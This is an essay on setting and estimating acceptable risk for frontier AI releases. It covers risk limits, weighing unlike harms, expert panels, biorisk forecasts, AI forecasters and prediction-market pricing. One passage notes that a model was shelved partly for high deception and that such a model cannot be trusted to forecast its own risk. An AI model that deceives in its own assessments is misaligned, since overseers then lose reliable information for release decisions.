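Companies can use a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that the Code requires companies to apply risk acceptance criteria, which are the conditions under which they will accept a risk, and to include a safety margin. The margin must allow for a model becoming more capable after testing, tests missing some of its abilities, and people getting around the safeguards.

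A company that expects to underestimate risk by up to half could apply a 1% limit by stopping when its forecast reaches 0.5%. The right margin depends partly on how often forecasts are wrong, which is a factual question, and partly on how bad it would be to exceed the limit.

The Code allows risk estimates in words as well as numbers. One of its examples combines "unlikely" with "high" impact. Another combines a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros, but uses the letters X and Y in place of figures. Companies now have a format for stating a risk, but still no agreed figure for the maximum acceptable risk.

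In 2025, Raman and colleagues published recommendations on intolerable risk that also include a safety margin. They propose thresholds for toxicity, deception, discrimination and socioeconomic harm as well as for weapons and cyberattacks. Ziosi and colleagues report that other researchers disagree with this approach because they see serious problems in describing harms to rights in the language of risk management.

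In an April 2026 review, Ziosi and colleagues found that companies still mostly rely on capability thresholds. These tend to show that harm is possible but not how likely it is, a problem Koessler and colleagues had complained about two years earlier. Methods for estimating risk have improved more than company practice has. In 2025, for instance, Barrett and colleagues built nine cybersecurity risk models that break an attack into steps and estimate how AI changes each one. A company could use models like these to turn a risk threshold into a capability threshold, at least for cyberattacks.

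A limit on the risk that a model adds also needs a baseline. Companies compare their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models. If each release may add half a percentage point to the risk from the previous one, six releases can add three points without any of them breaking the limit. A board that cares about total risk should therefore keep the baseline at one fixed date.

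### Adding up unlike harms

Money and deaths are hard to compare, and a release can affect other things too. Suppose releasing now would also make 10,000 job applicants lose interviews because of their ethnicity, a fault that three more months of work would fix. If each death counts as $5 million, releasing now is $100 million better than waiting, before counting the applicants. The company should then release now only if each case of discrimination counts as less than $10,000.

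Many people would refuse to answer a question like that, because they don't think a benefit to users can make up for discrimination. A weighted formula can represent this view only if the weight on discrimination is so large that it overrides everything else.

Ziosi and colleagues treat how to compare competing objectives as an open problem. They consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions with high uncertainty and harms that are hard to quantify. Another method is to score each option on several criteria and weight the criteria, but somebody still has to choose the weights. In robust decision making, which climate planners use, analysts test each option against many possible futures and look for one that does reasonably well in most of them. This helps more when people are unsure what will happen than when they disagree about how much discrimination matters.

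A board could instead set a separate limit for each kind of harm, but then it might lose track of the total. American regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast in rocket launches, then replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. They could combine the limits because all three measured harm to people in the same way. A board would have to choose weights before it could add a probability of mass death to a rate of discrimination.

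The most practical approach is probably to use weights where people accept the comparison and fixed limits where they don't. In the example, the board could require the company to fix the hiring fault before any release, then use weights for the remaining harms. The trade-off remains, since insisting on the fix may cost users $1 billion, but this approach lets the board say plainly that it is willing to accept that cost.

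### Wants that no measure captures

Even a long list of outcomes will leave some out. People may care whether a model makes public debate worse or leaves students less able to think for themselves, and no statistic measures either very well.

Hanson replies that a rough measure is better than none. If people care about beautiful city centres, several independent commissions could rank them, and the median ranking could count towards national welfare. He accepts that paying teachers by test scores can lead them to neglect whatever the tests miss. But he thinks this problem matters less for people who bet on outcomes, because they can tolerate noisy measures and, unlike teachers, don't have to put in hidden effort.

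That addresses random error. Systematic error is more serious, because a board that leaves public debate out of its measure will consistently favour releases that damage public debate. Hanson suggests that legislators improve the measure by comparing the choices it would lead to with the choices they think are right. A board could test a measure on past releases in the same way before using it for new ones.

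Bets also cannot cover human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay them off. This is a large exception for AI, since some of the people most worried about releases fear that outcome. Hanson suggests that the welfare measure could include later estimates of how close the world came to destruction. The measure would then depend on expert judgment, which the market was supposed to improve on.

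The legal scholar Michael Abramowicz would avoid defining the measure in advance. In the alternative he debated with Hanson, forecasters predict how evaluators will judge a policy once its effects are known. A panel could review an AI release after a year and consider harms nobody had thought to list. Abramowicz says it isn't clear who would make worse mistakes, the evaluators or legislators writing a formula.

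For AI releases, deaths and financial losses can go into a formula, but harms that are hard to define in advance seem better suited to later evaluation. The drawback of later evaluation is that forecasters would have to predict the panel's opinions as well as the model's effects. If they expected the panel to be hostile to the company, their forecasts would reflect that too.

### Measures that become targets

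A measure can work well until people have a reason to improve their score, a problem often called Goodhart's law. Hanson recalls the proverbial Soviet factory that was rewarded for the weight of the nails it produced and made a few enormous ones.

Surveys are especially vulnerable to manipulation by respondents. *Questions about Futarchy* (2005), on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, points out that if governments used happiness polls to judge policies, opponents of the government might say they were unhappy to make it look bad. Self-reports of personal finances already show a similar pattern. A company that judged its releases by user satisfaction would have the same problem once users knew that their answers affected which models they could keep.

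Incident counts have a different weakness, which is that they can fall just because users report less. Suppose a model causes 100 incidents a year and users report 40 of them. A new safeguard would cut incidents to 80 and reports to 32. A more tedious reporting form would leave incidents at 100 but cut reports to 20. If the company's goal is fewer reported incidents, the form works better than the safeguard.

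This can happen without anyone falsifying anything. Hanson acknowledges that decision makers can raise a measured score either by improving the thing they care about or by increasing the error in the measurement. He thinks the problem is often manageable, since rich countries have kept corruption in their GDP figures to tolerable levels even though a lot depends on them.

AI incidents are counted much less systematically than GDP is measured. Reporting to public databases is largely voluntary, and the databases are hard to combine. Hanson suggests having several agencies measure the same thing and taking the median, which would help as long as they don't all rely on the company's own reports. A board could also use measures with different weaknesses, such as hospital records, insurance claims and random checks of conversations, none of which would be affected by a longer reporting form.

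The people who define the measure can also misuse it. Hanson notes that legislators who wanted a particular road could add a large bonus for building it to the measure of national welfare. He would let courts strike out terms like this. A company's board could similarly add $10 billion to its measure for a launch before October. The company could have its outside reviewers check that the measure counts outcomes and doesn't simply reward the decision the board already wanted.

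### Values that change with experience

People sometimes find out what they want only after they see what happens. Suppose a board counts hours of use as a benefit of a companion chatbot, and forecasters predict that people will spend many hours with it. They do, but the board then learns that the heaviest users have stopped seeing their friends, and it starts to count those hours as a harm. The board regrets deploying the chatbot even though the forecast was accurate.

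The economist Tyler Cowen objected to futarchy in 2007 because he thought values and beliefs cannot easily be separated. He has also said that bad governance is too complex a problem to solve by predicting the effects of policies, and that he wouldn't want to run an entire government on prediction markets. In *Cowen Disses Futarchy*, Hanson replies that voting, courts and constitutions are also far simpler than the problems they deal with, and that nobody rejects them for that reason.

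Hanson is right that complexity alone is no reason to reject an institution. But his reply doesn't address Cowen's point about separating values from beliefs, which the chatbot example suggests is the stronger objection. A written measure can still be useful, but this objection means that the board needs a way to correct it.

The simplest way is to revise the measure on a schedule. If the board may change the measure only in January, it can learn from experience without adjusting the measure to suit a particular release. The board should also publish its reasons for each change. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification.

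A year is a long time when models come out every few months, so Hanson also proposes a veto. A policy would pass only if one market predicted that it would raise welfare as defined today and no second market predicted that it would lower welfare as defined a year from now.

Suppose the board in the release example currently puts the cost of an incident at $50 billion. This is below the break-even figure of about $67 billion, so it favours release. Forecasters see a 60% chance that the board will raise its figure to $100 billion within a year. The expected figure is then $80 billion, which is enough to trigger the veto.

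This would catch some mistakes early, but only by stopping releases that the board would come to regret. It cannot approve a release that the board would later wish it had allowed. Hanson also admits that it would give more power to representatives with private information about how the definition will change. A plain veto for the board would be easier to run, but the board could then use it whenever it disliked a forecast. Requiring the board to give written reasons and amend the measure accordingly would limit that.

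### People who have no say

Most of the people a release could harm have no vote on the company's board, and many live outside the country that regulates it. Hanson suggests that a nation might give 10% weight to any person anywhere and 50% to its allies, its possible future children and likely migrants.

Weights like these can decide whether the company releases. If 1,500 of the 2,000 deaths would happen abroad and each counts for a tenth as much, the total is equivalent to 650 domestic deaths. At $10 million each, the cost of an incident falls from $70 billion to $56.5 billion, and the company should release instead of waiting. The forecast is the same in both cases, and only the weight given to deaths abroad differs.

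American nuclear regulators could set risk limits for people living within one mile and within 50 miles of a plant. Koessler and colleagues point out that AI companies offer their services worldwide, so a limit on AI risk may have to cover harm anywhere. There is a good case for counting every death equally, since people abroad are exposed to the risk without agreeing to it.

Limits on the risk to each individual would give some extra protection, because the total risk can look acceptable even when most of it falls on a small group. American gas facilities have to meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. A company could likewise set a lower limit for risks to children.

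### Who should set the limit

Companies currently set most of the limits, although they profit from lenient ones. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies, which should set limits only where regulators have not.

A regulator would still need a mandate, which a legislature can provide. Legislatures have already begun to define which harms are serious enough to count. California's AI law, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. But a risk threshold needs a probability as well as a severity. Legislators may prefer not to set one, since voting for a 1% chance of 50 deaths looks much worse than voting for "acceptable" risk.

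A legislature would be slower than a regulator, though Hanson argues that slowness matters less for values than for forecasts if values change more slowly. The legislature could set the acceptable probability for a few levels of harm and review it every few years. The regulator could then turn these probabilities into rules for particular kinds of model and update the rules as the forecasts changed.

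Public panels could help set the weights. According to Ziosi and colleagues, researchers have proposed using public input and panels of different interest groups to set AI risk thresholds, but methods for involving affected people remain limited or underused. Panels would probably do best with narrow questions. Members don't need to know how a model works to say whether avoiding a death is worth more than $8.3 million, and in the release example that answer is enough to decide between releasing and waiting.

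## Forecasts from panels of experts

Once a board or regulator has written down what it wants, it needs probabilities for the possible outcomes. Most AI harms have too few past cases to calculate these from, so organizations use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities from specialists and combining them. The nuclear industry has used it for decades. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) mentions an assessment of five American nuclear plants in which several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years.

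### How a panel reaches a number

The organizers start by choosing a question with a definite answer. "Will AI make biological attacks more likely?" is too vague, because two people could expect the same future and still answer differently. "Will a human-caused epidemic kill more than 100,000 people in 2028?" is much better, though whoever picks that number of deaths has already judged which harms matter.

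The best-known procedure is the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. Each expert reads the same briefing and privately writes down a probability and the reasons for it. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary, including the reasons behind unusually high or low answers, and the experts revise their estimates. They repeat this until the answers stop changing much. Because nobody knows who wrote what, a junior specialist can disagree with a famous professor without personal consequences.

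The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a variant in which the experts discuss their first estimates before making a second and final set. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use it for AI in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They ask each expert for a lowest plausible value (say, 0.1%), a highest plausible value (3%), a best guess (0.5%), and how confident the expert is that the truth lies within the range (80%). Thinking about both ends of the range makes people less overconfident.

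A three-round Delphi study usually takes three or four months, longer than OpenAI planned to leave between GPT-6 Astra and its successor. A company on that schedule would have to keep a panel on call or ask experts in advance about abilities future models might have.

### Averaging small probabilities

Experts' probability estimates for rare events often differ by huge factors. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters for the chance of a very large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028. A quarter said 0.005% or less, and another quarter said 1% or more, at least 200 times as high.

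When experts' forecasts differ widely, the method of combining them can matter more than the forecasts themselves. Suppose five experts put the chance of a serious incident at 0.005%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. The organizers could take the mean, the median (the middle answer), or the geometric mean (the fifth root of the product of the five numbers).

| Method | Original answers | Highest answer falls from 10% to 5% | Lowest answer falls from 0.005% to 0.00005% |
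|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.3% | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| Median | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Geometric mean | 0.27% | 0.24% | 0.11% |

A board with a 1% risk limit would hold the model back if it used the mean, but release it if it used either of the other two measures. The mean depends almost entirely on the most worried expert's estimate, while the geometric mean is sensitive to the least worried expert's. That expert can cut the panel's figure by more than half by changing one tiny estimate to another.

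If the board thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, the correct probability is the mean of their answers. But people are bad at telling 0.005% from 0.00005%, and a single careless answer of 10% can dominate the mean. The median protects against that, but it also ignores an outlier who knows something the others don't. The board can check the written reasons to see whether the expert who said 10% had a good argument. It should still choose the method before it sees the answers, so that it can't pick the one that permits the release.

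### The 2025 study of biological risk

The most relevant survey of forecasters so far is *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). Its panel consisted of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists, most of them "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The panel estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again assuming that language models had gained particular abilities.

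These abilities included matching the best of several teams of virologists on a test about fixing failed laboratory experiments and enabling half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. The panel also considered what would happen if AI companies protected their models against misuse and governments required firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

| Assumption | Specialists' median estimate of the yearly risk |
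|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top virology team | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protected models and DNA screening | 0.4% |

The generalists gave similar answers for the effect of the abilities.

Most of the panel expected models to gain the abilities between 2030 and 2040. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model could match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test by April 2025. By then, models had probably also reached a second ability, a strong score on long written questions about biological threats.

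If we take the panel's answers literally, the yearly risk was now 1.5%. But when Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters a similar question some months later, the median was 0.3%, the same as the original baseline. These forecasters may not have known about the test result, or may have considered it less important. The original panel, when told to imagine a model that could pass the test, may also have pictured one far better than o3 at everything else. A board that had adopted 1.5% as its forecast would have relied on a number that other well-informed people did not accept once the condition was met.

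### From the panel's numbers to a release decision

Suppose a company has a model that would enable half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and no competitor has anything similar. The panel estimates that releasing it without protections would raise the yearly risk of an epidemic from 0.3% to 1.25%. If an epidemic kills 100,000 people, that adds 950 expected deaths a year. With protections and DNA screening, the risk would rise only to 0.4%, which adds 100 expected deaths a year.

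| Value placed on avoiding a death | Cost per year without protections | Cost per year with protections |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $4.75 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $10 million | $9.5 billion | $1 billion |

If the model is worth $3 billion a year to its users, two directors who disagree by a factor of two about the value of a life would both release it with protections but not without them. If it is worth $7 billion a year, they would disagree about releasing it without protections.

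The panel leaves other value judgments to the board, such as whether deaths abroad count fully and whether one epidemic with 100,000 deaths is worse than 100,000 separate fatal accidents. The 100,000 figure is the minimum for the event in the question, so the true expected toll is higher.

The company would also have to be careful with the forecast, because the panel's estimates are for a world in which AI has these effects, whoever made it. If a competitor had already released a similar model, the company's release would add less risk. The 0.4% figure also depends on a law about DNA orders, which AI companies can't enact. A company that released its model before the law existed couldn't use that figure.

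### What a laboratory trial found

A panel's forecast for 2028 can't be scored yet, but forecasters have had one good test on a related question. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomized trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks trying to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use language models from the summer of 2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed.

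Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters (30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists) how many people in each group would complete all three tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
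| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The group with language models did slightly worse, though the difference was not statistically significant. If the groups were about equal in size, roughly four people succeeded with language models and five without. A trial this small can't rule out a modest benefit, but the result counts against the forecasters, because at a success rate of 27%, about 20 people would have succeeded.

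The virologists made the worst forecasts, perhaps because they have forgotten how hard basic laboratory work is for a beginner. This is weak evidence, since there were only 17 virologists and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Still, it is a reason to include some generalists on a panel, as the 2025 study did.

Parry and colleagues then told the forecasters the results and asked again about the risk of a large outbreak. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the estimates moved closer together. That is a small change for such a surprising result, but it is reasonable if most of the risk comes from skilled people or from laboratory accidents, which the definition of "human-caused" includes. The forecasters also said they would put the risk at 0.7% if a repeat of the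 trial found that language models raised success from 5% to 25%.

Forecasters expected language models to pass the virology test much later than they did, and to be more useful in a laboratory than they were. The second mistake is more worrying for a release decision, because a company can test its model directly but needs a panel to estimate how much harm would follow. The main evidence on how well the panel estimates harm is that it overestimated one of the steps leading to harm. The laboratory trial is also out of date as evidence about the far more capable models companies are releasing in late 2026.

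### How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Forecasters have a longer record on AI progress, and most of their recent mistakes have been underestimates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

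Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. This was higher than most forecasts, but models reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of the year, and the companies passed $100 billion by July.

Forecasters made their largest errors in research mathematics. In December 2024, the median answer from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters put the chance of AI solving one within the year at 5%.

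Todd blames his errors partly on doubt about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He also misread the shape of the trend. Test scores tend to follow a curve on which going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a model that has just doubled a low score may be about to gain many more points.

However, the record is better than Todd's examples suggest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts with the results and finds several close matches. On FrontierMath, for example, forecasters expected 40% and the best score was 40.7%. But their forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 percentage points too low. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far.

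Subject expertise has not reliably made forecasts more accurate. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-term risks with 169 superforecasters and domain experts. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

A board could respond by assuming that abilities will arrive sooner than its panel says. If the panel expects a dangerous ability in four years, the company should have the safeguards ready in two. Raising every forecast of harm in the same way would be a mistake, because the forecast for the laboratory trial was too high.

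### Breaking a harm into steps

People find it hard to say how likely an AI-assisted cyberattack is, but somewhat easier to say how likely a criminal group is to get into a hospital's network. Murray and colleagues therefore break a harm into parts and get an estimate for each. They choose a set of scenarios, lay out the steps in each, and estimate the risk without AI. Then they pick tests of AI ability relevant to each step, ask experts how the risk changes with the test scores, and combine the results.

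For cyberattacks, the parts are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of getting through each step, and the damage from a success. Suppose 100 groups each make five attempts a year. Each attempt has four steps, with success chances of 50%, 40%, 50% and 20%, each assuming the earlier steps worked. Multiplying these gives a 2% chance of success, so 10 of the 500 attempts succeed. If each success does $3 million in damage, the total is $30 million a year.

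If a new model raises the chance of success at the second step from 40% to 60%, there will be 15 successes and $45 million of damage. If it also lets each group make twice as many attempts, the damage rises to $90 million. A company that tested only how much its model helps with the second step would miss half of that damage.

To connect the parts to a particular model, Murray and colleagues show experts a test task and ask them to suppose it is the hardest a model can reliably solve. The experts then estimate the chance that a criminal group with that model would get through the step. They do this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. When a new model comes out, the company can run the test and look up the estimate without calling the experts back for another Delphi study, which would take months.

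This works only if test scores predict well how much a model helps real people. The biology results give reason to doubt that they do, because a model matched top virologists on a test, but novices using language models did no better in the laboratory.

Small errors also multiply. If the experts overestimate each of the four steps by a quarter, the final figure will be about 2.4 times too high. Because the same experts estimate every step, their errors could well be in the same direction. Murray and colleagues account for uncertainty with a simulation that repeatedly picks one expert at random, draws values from that expert's ranges, and calculates the total. This gives a range of possible damage, but it can't correct a mistake that all the experts share.

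Splitting a forecast into smaller steps makes each step easier to picture, but it doesn't always help, because a detailed scenario leaves out other routes that an expert might have allowed for in a single overall guess. Murray and colleagues also admit that their method favours kinds of attack that have happened before and probably underestimates rare disasters. The method also doesn't account for easier attacks attracting more attackers.

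As a check, one reviewer was given twelve probabilities to review, three of which had been secretly changed along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. Organizers of any panel could easily do the same, though one careful reviewer doesn't prove much about the others.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, suggest how such risk models could fit into regulation. Developers would build the models, independent experts would audit them, and regulators would compare the results with a limit set in advance by policymakers. This separates the value judgment from the factual estimates, but developers still produce the initial estimates, so a lot depends on how well the auditors check them.

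Auditors would have little to audit against at present. The EU's Code of Practice asks companies for "state of the art" risk modelling, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds no consensus about what that is. Nuclear engineers can specify most of the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose AI model that millions of people use for different things.

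### A survey of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader range of risks than a risk model, which examines a few scenarios in depth. It reports a three-round Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk over five years. For each risk, the experts divided their probability among five levels of severity. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to society on a similar scale.

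The experts estimated the chance of catastrophe from 24 AI risks under two scenarios. If organizations and governments carried on as they were, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If they adopted practical mitigations, all 24 risks stayed above 5%, but only five stayed above 10%: dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralization of power.

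These numbers are far higher than those in the biological study. Its yearly risk of 0.3% comes to about 1.5% over five years, and that is for an event with far fewer deaths. The numbers differ partly because Saeri and colleagues asked about much broader categories and counted financial losses. They also report means, which a few very high estimates can raise, while the biological study reports medians.

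The scale may have raised the answers too. An expert who has no idea what will happen and spreads the probability evenly over the five levels assigns 20% to catastrophe. If the 24 risks were independent, a 5% chance for each would mean a 71% chance of at least one catastrophe in five years, even with mitigations. The risks overlap, so 71% isn't the right total, but I doubt many of the experts would accept anything close to it.

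Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. A company could reasonably use the rankings to decide which harms to study first, but it couldn't use the percentages in a release decision, because the experts compared two futures for the whole world rather than the options for any one model.

### Language models as forecasters

Panels are slow and expensive, and in 2026 language models became a serious alternative. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) explains that an AI forecaster is usually an ordinary frontier model plus a program that guides it through a long research process.

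Researchers can test AI forecasting systems fairly only on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. If the event has already happened, the model may have learned the answer in training or found it through a search. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives this as a reason to distrust claims based on old questions. Epoch AI explains that ForecastBench avoids the problem by using unresolved questions from prediction markets (where people bet on events) and from databases.

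*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) found that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of large language models on ForecastBench. The gap had probably closed by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so the models are being compared with human forecasts that are two years old. Good Judgment is a superforecasting firm with an obvious interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, points out that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price on market questions, and that 442 of the forecasters tested did worse than that price. None reliably beat it. A company asking about its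 own unreleased model would have no market price to start from.

Live contests between people and programs avoid the first objection. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters from the website Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer 2026 lead could easily be due to chance, but four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest that August. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of those agents.

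On ordinary questions, the best AI forecasters are now about as good as the best people. A release decision needs a conditional forecast for each option, and the evidence that AI forecasters match the best people is weaker there. Around November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. When Alexander wrote in November 2026, the experts he spoke to thought models had improved but were still behind top superforecasters. AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress, as people have.

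### Simulated panels

Lorenz and Fritz used language models to run a whole Delphi study. They told a model to answer as five different experts, had it write a summary of their reasons, and gave each simulated expert a chance to revise its answer. The process costs very little, and they could repeat it whenever new evidence arrived.

Nobody can check an estimate of how often a future attack would succeed, so Lorenz and Fritz tested the method on known results. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a set of cybersecurity tasks and asked the panel to estimate it from the other agents' results. For the two frontier models they used, the correlation between estimates and true values was between 0.91 and 0.98, and the average error was about five percentage points.

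That is impressive, but filling a gap in a table of similar results is much easier than predicting what criminals will do. An error of five points would also be useless to a board trying to tell a 0.5% risk from a 2% one. The simulated experts' plausible ranges were also too narrow, containing the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test.

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three studies that had used human experts, two on cybersecurity and one on melting ice sheets, and the simulated panels agreed with the human ones on most questions. This agreement is some reassurance that the method produces sensible answers, but it can't show that the answers are right, because human experts can be wrong. A simulated panel that matched the virologists would have repeated their mistaken forecast of a 40% success rate in the laboratory trial.

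Five simulated experts also have fewer reasons to disagree than five people, because the same model produces all their answers. The whole panel will share any blind spot the model has.

### When a company's model forecasts its own risk

A company in a hurry would probably run the panel on its newest model, which may be its most capable. If the company also wants to release that model, the forecast could fail just when the board needs it. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it showed high levels of deception, so an estimate from that model of how often it would deceive people would have been of very little use.

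Honest models have a similar problem. A model that doesn't recognize a way it could be misused may fail to refuse that misuse and also leave it out of the forecast.

Forecasts that take little effort to produce are also easy to repeat. Lorenz and Fritz traced one disagreement with a human panel to an ambiguous question, reworded it and ran the panel again, which was good practice. But suppose a company's limit is 1% and different wordings give answers between 0.5% and 3%. If staff look for ambiguities only when the answer is above 1%, they will end up with a low number even if everyone is honest.

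An outside assessor could prevent this by fixing the question, the evidence and the number of runs in advance, and by using models from several developers. Hiding the name of the model under assessment may reduce accuracy, though it seems like another safeguard. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and the tests, the correlation with the true results mostly disappeared.

The assessor could instead show the panel the same test results twice, once under the company's name and once under a competitor's, and compare the two forecasts. If the panel forecast that the model would be safer when it carried the company's name, the board would know not to use the panel for this job.

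## How prediction markets and decision markets work

Anyone who thinks a prediction market's current forecast is wrong can bet money to change it, whereas only invited members can change an expert panel's forecast.

### Reading a price as a probability

The basic contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose the event is a serious incident within a year of a model's release. Someone who thinks the chance is 2% expects the contract to pay 2 cents on average, so they gain by buying it for less than 2 cents or selling it for more. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down. When nobody wants to trade further, we can read the price as the traders' combined estimate of the probability.

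Whoever issues the contracts doesn't have to take any risk. Hanson explains that a bank can sell a pair of contracts for $1, one that pays $1 if the event happens and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one will pay out, so the bank always breaks even. The buyer keeps one contract and sells the other.

Traders usually disagree, so it isn't obvious whose probability the price represents. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, give conditions under which it is the average belief. They assume that each trader maximizes the expected logarithm of their wealth, which makes people cautious about staking too much. A trader with wealth y who believes the probability is q will then respond to a price of p by buying this many contracts:

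Contracts bought = y × (q − p) / (p × (1 − p))

A negative number of contracts means selling. If one trader has $30,000 and believes the probability is 1%, and another has $10,000 and believes it is 5%, then at a price of 2 cents the first wants to sell as many contracts as the second wants to buy. That price is the average of their beliefs weighted by their money. Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest that the weighting may help if people who have judged well in the past have become richer.

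With other attitudes to risk, the price differs from the average belief. Wolfers and Zitzewitz calculate that the gap is typically within one percentage point when beliefs are moderately spread out. A gap of that size hardly matters for an election contract priced at 55 cents, but a board trying to distinguish a 2% risk from a 0.5% risk can't ignore it, especially as the gap tends to be largest for prices near zero or $1.

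*Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2006) studies traders who don't mind risk and so stake everything they have whenever they disagree with the price. At a price of 2 cents, 98% of such traders would think the true chance was lower than 2%, and their average belief could be anywhere from 0.04% to 3.96%. Few people bet like this, but the example gives a reason not to treat a very low price as a precise forecast.

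A low price can also be wrong because correcting it earns traders too little. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if there is an incident within a year costs 2 cents, and a trader knows the chance is 0.5%. They can pay 98 cents for a contract that pays $1 if there is no incident, but their expected return over the year is only about 1.5%. If a savings account pays 4%, they will leave the price alone. Hanson would solve this by settling bets in an asset that earns a return, such as shares in an index fund.

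People may also buy contracts as insurance. A hospital that would lose money in a cyberattack might pay 3 cents for a contract it thinks is worth 2, just as it pays more for fire insurance than it expects to claim. If enough buyers do this, the price will be higher than anyone's estimate of the risk.

### A program that always offers a price

An ordinary market needs two people who disagree and want to trade at about the same time. A question about one company's unreleased model may not attract two such people. An automated market maker removes the need for a second trader. It is a program that always offers to trade at a price set by a formula, and a sponsor covers its losses.

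The best-known formula is the logarithmic market scoring rule, which Hanson (2007) describes in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*. Let q1 be the number of "incident" contracts the program has sold and q2 the number of "no incident" contracts. The program keeps track of a cost:

C = b ln(e^(q1/b) + e^(q2/b))

Anyone who buys contracts pays the amount by which C rises. The price of a very small purchase of "incident" contracts is:

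Price of "incident" = e^(q1/b) / (e^(q1/b) + e^(q2/b))

The price of "no incident" has q2 in the numerator instead, so the two prices always add to $1. The sponsor chooses b. With a larger b, each trade moves the price less, but the sponsor can lose more.

Suppose b is $10,000 and nobody has traded yet. Both prices are 50 cents, and C is $10,000 × ln 2, or $6,931.47. A trader who thinks an incident is unlikely buys 10,000 "no incident" contracts. C rises to $13,132.62, so the trader pays the difference of $6,201.15, or about 62 cents per contract. The price of "no incident" is now 73.1 cents, and the price of "incident" has fallen to 26.9 cents. A second trader, who believes the chance of an incident is 2%, then buys "no incident" contracts until the price of "incident" falls to 2 cents.

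| | Price of "incident" afterwards | Result if no incident | Result if incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trader buys 10,000 "no incident" | 26.9 cents | Gains $3,799 | Loses $6,201 |
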